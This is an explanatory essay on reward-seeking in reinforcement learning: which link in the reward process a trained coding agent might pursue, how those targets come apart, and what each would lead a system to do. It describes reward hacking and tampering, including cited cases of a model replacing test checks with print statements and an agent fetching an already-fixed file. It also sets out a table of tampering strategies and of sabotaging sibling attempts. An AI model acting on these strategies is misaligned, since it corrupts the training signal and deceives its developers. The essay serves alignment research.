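# Which signal in the reward process a trained AI system might come to pursue

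## The question and the background it needs

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score "reward". Developers train large language models this way to write software and operate computers, and there is a long-running dispute over whether a system trained this way will come to pursue reward for its own sake. In practice, reward is a chain of events, and a system could in principle come to pursue any one of them, but much of the dispute treats reward as a single thing.

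A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files. *Sandman* (2026) describes a training set-up in which the agent tries to repair a fault in an existing program inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When the agent stops, the training software extracts its changes, applies them to the original program in a second sandbox, and runs a set of tests there. *Li²SAO* (2026) gives the scoring rule of a similar system. The software restores the protected test files, undoing any edits the agent made to them, and then runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test that the repair should fix now passes and every test that passed before still does; otherwise it is 0. The software stores the reward with the record of the attempt. Later another program, the learner, reads a batch of scored attempts and changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine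 how the model behaves.

Suppose that after many thousands of attempts the agent repairs programs reliably. It may have come to care about programs that work, or instead about tests that pass, the grader's score, the number in storage, the number that the learner reads, or the change in its own weights. Its success does not show which, because these nearly always occur together in ordinary training. The *reward process* is the whole chain from the result of an action, through grading and recording, to the change in the weights. A *measurement point* is a link in that chain where somebody could read off "the reward".

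### Where the question comes from

The question took this form in a thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how ordinary training could lead to AI takeover and a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues on agents that intervene in how their own reward is provided. Ngo thought both accounts of AI risk put too much weight on systems that learn the goal of getting high reward. The exchange took place between August 2022, when one of the two works came out, and March 2023.

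Ngo argued, first, that reward should be hard to learn as a goal because it is an abstract concept, remote from anything the system observes. People, similarly, care about pleasure and pain but hardly at all about the wiring that connects the brain's reward centres to the rest of the brain. Second, even a system that did learn this goal might not seek power, because "reward" has no obvious meaning outside training, and its meaning within training depends on the details of the algorithm. Ngo connected this with Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner saw no strong reason to focus on reward-optimising systems at all, but Ngo thought there was a fairly good one, since training reinforces whatever gets high reward.

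Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied in the same thread that the comparison with people proves less than it seems to. Applied to AI, it would imply only that systems may not care about the rewards that enter the weight update; "they may instead care about the rewards that get entered into the dataset", or about something further *upstream* (earlier in the causal chain) that closely tracks those rewards. Christiano then asked whether it matters which of these a system cares about "as long as it's perfectly correlated on the training set".

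That is a real challenge to Ngo. If two targets call for the same actions in every training episode, the scores cannot favour one over the other, and nobody can tell from training alone which the system has. But a system also acts outside training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen, makes the general point that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. This is less obvious for targets as close together as a number in storage and the same number a moment later in the learner's memory.

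### Reinforcement learning in outline

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action a system might take in a given situation. For a coding agent, the policy is the language model, and its weights (written θ in papers) determine these probabilities. An *episode* is the set of actions that share one reward in training, here a single attempt at one repair.

*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) lays out the usual formalism. Each step t carries a reward r_t, and the *return* of an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it,

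G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With test-based grading most of these terms are zero: the reward is 0 until the agent stops, and then it is 0 or 1. The aim of training is to raise J(θ), the average return over the episodes that the policy produces.

The learner raises it by *gradient updates*. A gradient is the direction in which a small change in the weights would most increase some quantity. For an action a in situation s, the learner computes the gradient of log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to that action, and moves the weights along it:

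change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

The multiplier A is the *advantage*, the reward or return minus a baseline. A positive A makes the action more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely. In group relative policy optimization, the method in *Sandman*, the baseline is the average reward over a group of attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures one of −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient, as *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, points out. An agent can therefore earn the highest possible reward without any effect on its weights. An attempt can also have no effect on the weights because equipment failed. The pipeline in *Li²SAO* discards an attempt whose sandbox never started, instead of counting it as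 a failed repair.

Reward enters the update as part of a multiplier, but it is usually not an input to the policy. In the coding task, the agent sees the bug report, the files and the output of its own commands, and the reward arrives after it has stopped. Theoretical work often treats reward as something the agent observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines the "observed reward" as the output of the reward process and the input to the agent. When the agent in that paper does not know the reward function, its later choices can depend on its earlier rewards. A language model trained on the coding task does not receive its reward during an episode, so any beliefs it has about that reward must come from elsewhere, such as text about how companies train AI or clues in the task.

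*Downstream* is the opposite of upstream. The score is downstream of the passed test, and the weight change is downstream of both. A *proxy* is a variable that agrees with another on the training data, so a system could pursue it instead. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give two well-known examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned to run to the right, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Højmark and colleagues regard the reward process as another such proxy, since a system can track what the grader approves instead of what the developers want.

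Some proxies lead to the thing they stand in for, as running to the right led to the coin and passing a test leads to a score. Others only correlate with it, as the hospital's identity did with the diagnosis.

### What "caring" means

In this literature, saying that a system cares about X means that its choices depend on its beliefs about what leads to X, and would change if those beliefs changed. This is a claim about behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) use the term "X-seeker" for a pattern within an AI that favours the actions it believes will lead to X. They offer this as an input-output model that helps to predict decisions, and do not claim that the network contains a distinct part that is a motive or a belief.

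Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking in a measurable way, as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A reward-seeker that thinks its reward depends on certain unit tests (small automatic checks of parts of a program) may go to great lengths to make them pass, but it would put that effort elsewhere if a cue convinced it that the tests no longer counted.

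The same method can work on individual links in the chain. Suppose the coding agent comes to believe that, for today's task, the software will ignore the test results and a human reviewer will set the score. If it keeps trying to make every test pass, even when doing so loses the reviewer's approval, then it cares about the tests. If it starts writing code to please the reviewer instead, it cares about something later in the chain, though we can't tell from this one change of belief whether that is the score, the stored number or the update.

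Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge two weaknesses in describing a system as seeking some X. First, the description can fit any behaviour, because one can always say that a system sought the very action it took. Their own example of a motivation is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. The description is therefore informative only where a single X predicts choices across many different situations. Second, it can be hard to tell a motive from a belief. An agent that hardcodes the expected answers to a faulty test may be seeking the reward, or training may have wrongly taught it that its developers want this. If the developers convince the agent that they don't, only the first explanation predicts that it will keep doing it.

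An AI system can earn reward without aiming at it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to score well by circling endlessly and hitting targets instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count it as a reward-seeker, because nothing suggests that it represented a grader or a reward. Mallen and Shlegeris borrow from Turner the simpler case of a robot with the habit "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". Reinforcement strengthens the habit because reward follows it, but no belief about reward triggers it. If the rewards and training stopped together, the robot would keep grabbing trash.

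The boundary is blurred, since a system can know more or less about its own situation. A model may also reason about graders in coding tasks but hardly ever in conversation, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. They use the term more broadly than most. It includes seeking the approval of evaluators and of monitors outside training, whether the system wants approval as an end in itself (a terminal goal) or as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). They also group "the grader" and "the reward signal" together, so a model can count as a reward-seeker in their sense even if it is unclear exactly which part of the reward process it pursues.

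### Inner alignment, reward hacking and reward tampering

A common division of the safety problem separates *outer alignment*, whether the training process rewards the right thing, from *inner alignment*, whether the goal the system learns matches what training rewards. Everitt and colleagues credit this division to Evan Hubinger and co-authors (2019). The boat race is an outer alignment failure because the points rewarded the wrong behaviour. In the coin example, the reward was for the coin but the agent learned a different goal, so inner alignment failed.

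Which link a system comes to pursue is a question about inner alignment, but the usual definition does not quite fit it, because "what training rewards" can itself mean the passed test, the score or the number in the update. Strictly, J(θ) refers to the number the learner uses, so an agent that cared only about writing working programs would count as misaligned with its training objective, even though it is the agent the developers hoped for. Everitt and colleagues treat their work as entirely about outer alignment. They assume an agent that optimises its observed reward and ask what it would then have reason to do.

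A trained system might cheat, and the terms for this overlap. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a first formal definition of it as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance on the true one. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never reduce the expected true return. This is a very strong condition, since they prove that it holds across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

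*Reward tampering* means interfering with the reward process itself. Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming a reward function as tampering. They distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that function receives. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) instead uses "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. It lists the parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with, including the machine register that holds the reward.

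Two coding cases show the difference between hacking and tampering. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a fault in a public software library and started downloading a version of the file that already contained the fix. This is hacking without tampering, because the tests would pass and the grader would work as designed, but the agent would not have worked out the repair. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the experimenters gave a model write access to its own evaluation, which the paper notes is unusual in production systems, and the model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements that could not fail. The paper calls this reward hacking, but it is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition.

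The second case doesn't prove that the agent wants reward, because it may have rewritten the test function to get a pass, to get the score that follows from a pass, or out of a habit like the robot's, formed because rewriting had been rewarded before. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to test whether the model still rewrites the function when it believes the result no longer affects its score.

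## The candidate targets, from task result to weight update

An experimenter who wants to run such a test must first say which links the system might be tracking, and what would move one of them while leaving the others alone. The coding agent's reward process has eight measurement points, in causal order:

1. The task truly done: the fault is gone and the program works for the people who use it, whether or not anybody checks. Everitt and colleagues call a reward that encourages exactly this the *intended reward*.
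2. The evidence the grader sees, which here means the agent's changes and the output of the tests.
3. The grader's judgement: pass or fail, or a score if the grader is a person or a reward model (a second network trained to score answers).
4. The number entered in the training data, which the learner later reads.
5. The return, which the learner works out for each action from that number and any others in the same episode.
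6. The advantage: the return or reward minus a baseline, often rescaled.
7. The gradient step, meaning the change that the learner makes to the weights because of this attempt.
8. Lasting influence on behaviour, or whatever is left of that change in the model that the developers finally deploy.

The task result and the evidence can differ when the tests cover too little, since a repair can pass them all and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test. The evidence and the judgement can differ when the grader makes a mistake, such as when a reviewer misreads a correct test report.

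Developers often change the number that records the grader's judgement before storing it. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system for training a language model on mathematics problems. The training system gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty for length. The penalty begins at 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore enters the training data as 0.5. An AI system that wanted a high number would have a reason to be brief, which one that wanted only to be judged correct would lack.

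The last two points also differ, because a later update can undo an earlier one, and developers can discard a version of a model after training it.

### The log file

Training software usually keeps a second record of the reward for people to read. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, includes a short teaching program that makes two lists of numbers from the same rewards. The program uses one list to weight the actions in the update and the other to report how well the episodes went. Overwriting the second list would change the reported performance but not the weight update.

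The second list is a *side copy*, a record that shares a cause with the reward used in training but has no effect on training. A log file is the usual example. As long as nobody interferes, the log and the training data agree perfectly. Passing the tests raises the number in both, but editing only the log doesn't change training.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by Alex Mallen, considers the opposite edit. Suppose a system wants a high value of the reward used for SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of making gradient updates) and finds a bug that lets it overwrite this value. Mallen expects it to use the bug even if the tests fail and the logged reward stays low. A system that wanted a high number in the log would have no use for this bug, but it would use one that let it edit the log. Until one of them finds a bug, both systems behave the same way, by passing tests.

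A log is harmless in this way only while nobody acts on it. If developers use logged scores to decide which version of a model to keep, an edit to the log can change the model's lasting influence, the last link in the chain, without changing any weights.

### Screening off

A later link *screens off* an earlier one if, once the later link is fixed, the earlier one makes no further difference to what follows. The learner never looks at the tests. It reads numbers, and given those numbers its arithmetic is the same whether the tests passed or not. Let U be the update, a the agent's actions, N the numbers that the learner reads and T the test result. Then

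P(U | a, N, T) = P(U | a, N)

The actions have to stay in the formula because the update makes whatever the agent did more likely. A genuine repair and a hacked one with the same score can have the same multiplier, but they push the weights in different directions. Once the stored number is fixed, the test result has no further effect on the update, but the behaviour that led to that result still does.

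The log does not screen off anything in the chain. Someone who knows that the log entry is 1 can still learn more about the update by checking whether the tests passed, because the log may be wrong and the learner doesn't use it.

Mallen applies the same idea further along the causal chain. Return lies between reward and influence on the deployed model, so it screens off reward. If an action has a high return in an episode that earned little reward overall, the return determines the update. Training therefore has some tendency to favour systems that track return rather than reward, but only when the two differ.

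### Return

An action's return leaves out rewards that came before the action, because the action cannot have caused them. OpenAI explains that including them would not change the gradient on average but would make each estimate of it noisier.

Suppose the grader gives a single reward R at the final step T. The return of the action at step t is then G_t = γ^(T−t) R, where γ is the discount for each step of delay. If γ is 1, as is common in training language models, every action's return equals the episode's reward, R. If γ is 0.99, an action taken 100 steps before the end has a return of about 0.37 R.

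*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), mentions a less obvious exception when describing an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers who use PPO on language models commonly subtract a small penalty from the reward at each token if the model drifts from a reference version of itself. The return then varies from token to token, even when the grader scores only the finished answer, because each token's return leaves out the penalties for earlier tokens.

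Mallen separates two kinds of reward-seeker at this point. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* chooses actions that lead to a higher reward for the episode. A *return-on-the-action seeker* seeks only a higher return for the action it is taking now. The two behave identically in training when each action's return equals the episode's reward, so in that case training scores are not evidence for one over the other. An episode need not be a single transcript. If developers also train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the checking is a separate episode.

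The two diverge when the trainer judges different actions by different criteria. Unequal returns alone are not enough because, as Mallen points out, with several rewards and ordinary discounting, an action that is good for its own return normally leaves the next action well placed too. MONA, by contrast, adds a term for an overseer's approval to the return of each action separately. Suppose an agent could take a first step that receives 0.1 less approval but allows the second step to receive 0.3 more. A system that wanted the highest total would take that step. A return-on-the-action seeker would not, because approval of the second step is not included in the multiplier for the first.

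Attributing a separate aim to every action of a language model may seem odd, particularly if an action is one token. Mallen accepts that limits on computation make this target somewhat less plausible for single tokens, but replies that the system does not have to reason about return each time because it could rely on conclusions it had reached earlier.

### Advantage, and four answers to one question

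GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the group, and the learner then rescales the difference. Answer i has the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is its reward, μ the group's average and σ the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. When the grader scores only finished answers, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an answer this same advantage.

If four answers earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the average by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. (This uses the definition of σ in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). The other common definition divides by one less than the group size and would give advantages of ±0.87.) The table shows the effects of various changes.

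| Change | Numbers the learner reads | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1, 0 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Second number set to 1 in the log only | 1, 0, 1, 0 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Second number set to 1 in the training data | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| All four set to 1 in the training data | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Third answer fails as well | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
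| First number set to 100 in the training data | 100, 0, 1, 0 | 1.73, −0.59, −0.56, −0.59 |

Editing the second number in the training data makes the update encourage a failed answer that it would otherwise discourage. The edit also lowers the values for the other answers, from 1 to 0.58 for the two real successes and to −1.73 for the remaining failure.

A system that aims at the stored number would achieve its aim by setting all four to 1, but a system that aims at reinforcement would gain nothing from doing so. Groups with equal rewards are common even without tampering. Bay and Yearick studied Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which they had measured success rates, and estimated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* describes a system that discards these groups and samples more questions until the batch is full.

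A lone success among four answers has an advantage of 1.73, while two successes have an advantage of 1 each. In a group of G answers, a lone success has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for the groups of 16 in *DAPO* and 7.9 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, notes more generally that advantages are larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all wrong.

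So a system that aims for high advantage benefits when its siblings (the other answers in its group) fail. Because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, one answer's advantage can rise only if others' fall. Mallen calls systems *zero-sum reward seekers* if they want their reward to be high relative to what other attempts at the same or similar inputs receive. If one attempt found a way to sabotage its siblings, GRPO would reinforce the sabotage.

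This also happens in versions of the method that subtract the average without dividing by σ, where the advantage of a success rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the other successful answer fails instead. PPO's baseline is a second network's estimate of the return to expect from the current situation, so PPO doesn't compare siblings. Mallen suggests this baseline could favour hostility to attempts at merely similar tasks, presumably because their successes raise the estimate.

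Two things limit sabotage in practice. Attempts that run in separate sandboxes usually cannot reach one another. Since the attempts all come from the same policy, a habit of sabotage would also tend to appear in several of them at once. If all four attempts ruined each other's work, every reward would be 0 and the update would reinforce nothing.

The last row of the table shows another difference between the stored number and the advantage. A system pursuing the largest possible number might write 100 or a million, but in a group of four, no number can give an answer an advantage above 1.73. Writing 100 raises the first answer's advantage no further than it would have risen if its one successful sibling had failed. It also causes the update to discourage that sibling, even though the sibling genuinely succeeded.

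### From advantage to reinforcement

A higher advantage does not always mean more reinforcement, partly because answer length can also matter. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each answer before combining the answers. If two correct answers have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth as much weight as each token of the shorter one. The method in *DAPO* weights all tokens equally instead.

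Another is that the push on a single answer and the size of the whole update can move in opposite directions. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group is

g = σ (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average gradient of log π over the correct answers and s₋ the average over the incorrect ones. (The formula leaves out clipping, the length weighting just described and other additions to the method.) With two successes out of four, σ is 0.5, and with one it is 0.43. The lone success gets a stronger push than either of the two did, but the multiplier on the group's whole update is smaller. "Being reinforced" could therefore mean that this answer becomes more likely, or that the weights change a lot, and the two would call for different behaviour.

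*Clipping* weakens the connection further. Generating answers is slow, so learners often make several updates from one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often led to destructively large changes in the policy, and they designed PPO to discourage them. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. For each action the learner tries to increase

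min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. A typical ε is 0.2. If A is positive, the expression stops growing once ρ passes 1.2, and the action contributes no further gradient from that batch. If A is negative, the same happens once ρ falls below 0.8. Movement in the wrong direction gets different treatment. If a good action has become less likely, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the gradient that would correct this remains in force.

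Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that the initial random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. They report an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit of any kind.

Mallen argues that, because of clipping, a system that pursues return can be reinforced less than one that pursues reinforcement directly. Suppose one method always earns an advantage of 1, while a second earns 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. An advantage of 1 may already be enough, over several updates, to raise ρ to its limit of 1.2. An advantage of 10 would reach that limit sooner but raise ρ no further. The first method would get the full increase every time and the second only one time in five, so a system that chose the second for its higher expected return would be reinforced less.

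The argument is sound in outline, but there are three reasons to expect a modest effect. First, clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, where ρ is exactly 1. *DeepSeekMath* reports only one update per batch, though the training in *DAPO* made 16. Second, Mallen says clipping prevents the probability of an action from changing by more than about 20% in a step, which is too strong. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping removes the incentive for larger changes without limiting the ratio itself, so updates for other actions can still move ρ past the limit. Third, extreme returns have to be available. A coding agent that earns 0 or 1 has no extremely high return to pursue, and GRPO's division by σ limits the advantage anyway. Mallen also allows that a system might still care about return but have little interest in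 very high values.

Since clipping applies to each action separately, it can also affect actions in the same episode differently. *DAPO* compares a token that had a probability of 0.01 with one that had 0.9. With ε at 0.2, the rare token's gradient disappears once its probability reaches 0.012. The common token's limit would be 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Two tokens with the same advantage can therefore differ in how much they can be reinforced. *DAPO* raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens could increase more.

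### What each target would lead a system to do

The table below assumes that each system cares about a single target, understands the reward process and has a safe opportunity to interfere with it. Mallen expects real systems to have less clear-cut motives. Mallen groups the later targets as *fitness-seeking*, which means pursuing one's own selection by training and deployment, or a near cause of that selection.

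Misleading the grader would help almost every system in the table, so catching a model doing it is weak evidence about which target the model has. What a model does with access to the training data is stronger evidence, because a system that cares about the grader's judgement, or about anything earlier in the process, has no reason to change the stored number. Editing only the log would suggest that the system cares about the log, or possibly that it wants to influence what the developers keep.

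| What the system aims at | If it could edit the log | If it could edit the training data | If it could mislead the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task truly done | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Does not, since the program would work no better |
| Evidence the grader sees | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Fakes the test output, even if the grader then ignores it |
| Grader's judgement | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone, since the judgement is already made | Misleads it by any means that wins approval |
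| Number in the training data | Leaves it alone | Writes the highest number it can | Does so if this is easier than editing |
| Return on the action | Leaves it alone | Raises only the rewards that count towards the current action | Misleads it about results that count towards that action |
| Advantage | Leaves it alone | Raises its own number and lowers its siblings' numbers | Makes its own answer look good and its siblings' answers look bad |
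| Gradient step in its favour | Leaves it alone | Does the same, but stops where clipping makes a higher number useless | Does the same, and avoids groups in which every answer gets the same score |
| Lasting influence on behaviour | Edits it if developers use it to choose which model to keep | Edits only if this strengthens its hold, and gives up reward if the edit would lead to its removal | Misleads it on the same condition |
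| Number in the log (side copy) | Writes the highest number it can | Leaves it alone | Does so, because a better judgement raises the logged number too |

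## Whether perfect correlation in training settles the matter

As long as the systems in that table cannot interfere with the reward process, most of them will repair programs and collect much the same rewards. This is why Christiano asked Ngo whether the choice of target matters if the candidates agree perfectly in training. An argument that it does not matter would run as follows:

1. Training responds only to what a system does, and not to why it does it.
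2. If two signals agree in every training episode, a system that pursues one earns the same reward as a system that pursues the other.
3. The rewards therefore cannot favour either target.
4. So it does not matter which one the system learns.

Steps 1 to 3 support indifference only about selection. Step 4 is about consequences, so it needs the further premise that the two targets call for the same actions in every situation the system meets after training, or differ only in harmless ways. Training does not guarantee this. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen compares this with human motives. Evolution favoured status-seeking, curiosity and a taste for risk in at least part of the ancestral population, and today these motives lead people into very different lives. Christiano had a reason to accept something like the missing premise, since he expected every version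 of the target to lead a capable system to seize power, but that is a separate argument about danger.

The earlier steps have weaknesses of their own.

### Equal reward, unequal learning

The grader in the coding example never examines the inside of the network, but developers could. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses "white-box" selection, in which developers measure the computations inside a model and favour some over others. They could then treat two systems differently even if both behave identically. A model has little deliberate control over its low-level computations, so these measurements should be harder for it to fake than behaviour. They may still be unreliable enough that accidental changes in the network produce misleading results.

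Even with ordinary grading, step 1 is true of the score but not of the update. The score depends only on behaviour, while the update strengthens whatever inside the model produced that behaviour. If one motive produced most of the successful attempts, the update mostly strengthens that motive.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a July 2026 post from an AI safety research group, works this out for a very small policy. The policy chooses among three actions, and each action i has a parameter θ_i that sets how likely it is. If p_i is the action's current probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward under the policy, the gradient update is

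change in θ_i ∝ p_i (r_i − r̄)

Suppose that actions A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and that A and B each earn a reward of 1 while C earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.7. But A's parameter rises by 0.14 and B's by only 0.07, because the policy chooses A twice as often. After this step, A is about 2.15 times as likely as B, up from 2. Geodesic proves that the ratio keeps growing as long as any worse action remains. When the learner estimates the gradient from a small sample of attempts, as in real training, even actions that start out equally likely tend not to stay that way, because whichever comes up more often in the first few samples gets ahead.

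The same mathematics applies if A and B are motives instead of actions. In a second version of the model, an "aligned" and a "misaligned" motive succeed equally often in training but lead to different behavior in new situations. Geodesic ran training from three starting mixtures of the two motives, and the learning curves were indistinguishable. Only the run that started with more of the aligned motive produced good behavior outside training.

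Rewards cannot distinguish between two perfectly correlated targets, but training can still end up favouring one, depending on what the model was like beforehand and on chance early in training. Geodesic adds that toy models do not prove that language models learn this way, and that the exact dynamics depend on how the policy is parameterised. It also cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and co-authors saw similar learning in language models, though they had built those models as mixtures of different behaviours.

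### When the system acts on one signal alone

Step 2 depends on what "agree in every training episode" means. Take the log file from the coding example. Let L be the number in the log and N the number the learner reads, and suppose that early in training the agent passes its tests in 30% of attempts. Anyone who looks through the records will find that N is 1 whenever L is 1:

P(N = 1 | L = 1) = 1

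Now suppose the agent discovers how to write to the log, and writes a 1 there every time without otherwise changing its work. In the notation of causal inference, do(L = 1) means that somebody sets L to 1 regardless of its usual causes. The agent's edit does nothing to the tests, so

P(N = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 0.3

The first equation describes an observed correlation, and the second describes the effect of an intervention. A system that pursues a high number in the log gets full reward if it raises the number by passing tests, but only 0.3 on average if it edits the log instead. Mallen and Shlegeris's theory therefore requires that a motive's correlation with selection persist under the AI's own optimisation. How well training rewards a motive can change as the system gains abilities. For example, a system that cannot edit the log can do well in training by pursuing a high number in it.

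Step 2 is therefore safe only if the signals agree in every episode that the two systems would produce, including any in which one of them tampers. Records of a well-behaved system cannot establish that. Agreement is more secure for a target on the causal path to the number that the learner reads. For example, passing more tests raises that number, provided that nothing between the tests and that number breaks.

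The problem is well known outside this debate as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of such failures. In one type, "causal" Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the measure may have no effect on the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model that learns to score length will then encourage longer answers that are no better.

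Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition of reward hacking on this idea. They start from a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a reward. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned:

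J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where J(π, R) is the average return of policy π under the true reward R. In their traffic simulation, the designers want short journeys and reward a high average speed, which goes with short journeys when cars drive the way people normally drive. The correlation broke down when a reinforcement learner optimised the speed. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, in the training of a language model from human feedback, and in a small grid world. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty for straying from the situations and actions typical of the base policy gives a guaranteed lower limit on the change in true reward. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be.

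*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in reward functions learned from people's preferences. Optimising a wrongly learned reward led the policy into situations that were unlike the reward's training data and in which the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

### How often the links come apart

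Perfect correlation is also rare, as Christiano himself said later in the exchange with Ngo. He described a chain of four events: the system does the task, people think it did the task, it gets high reward, and gradient descent selects it. Human evaluations do not perfectly track whether the task was done, so by default doing the task and getting high reward will diverge in many training episodes. A model that aims only to do the task will then get less reward than one that aims for a good evaluation.

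Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 repair tasks have a faulty test that rejects any correct repair. An agent that makes only correct repairs scores 0 on those 20 and averages at most 0.98, while an agent that aims to pass the tests can average 1. The rewards therefore differ between these two targets, and they are higher for passing the tests than for making the correct repairs the developers wanted.

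Some pairs of signals are much harder to separate than others. The grader's verdict and the number the learner receives differ only if there is a bug, tampering or a deliberate adjustment such as a length penalty. The argument from perfect correlation is therefore strongest for adjacent signals late in the reward process, and weakest for the distinction developers care about most, between the task and somebody's judgement of it.

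Mallen and Shlegeris agree that flawed rewards put the intended motives at a disadvantage. They say developers can reduce it by grading more accurately, or by changing the training instructions to ask for whatever the grader rewards. They doubt that the disadvantage is decisive, because developers do not train models to optimal behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have increased their reward. A mostly well-intentioned system might also pick up a few minor bad habits for the cases where good intentions lose reward.

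In Geodesic's model, a target that earns less reward can last for a while. When faithful work earned 0.8 on average and hacking earned 1, a policy that began with little tendency to hack learned the faithful solution first, then moved to hacking with enough further training. The variety of tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on another toy model, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

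### CoinRun and the number of separating cases

Experiments with simple games show what can happen when two targets agree in all or nearly all of training. The best known, the source of the earlier coin example, used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. On test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

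They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The scores can mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference could come entirely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

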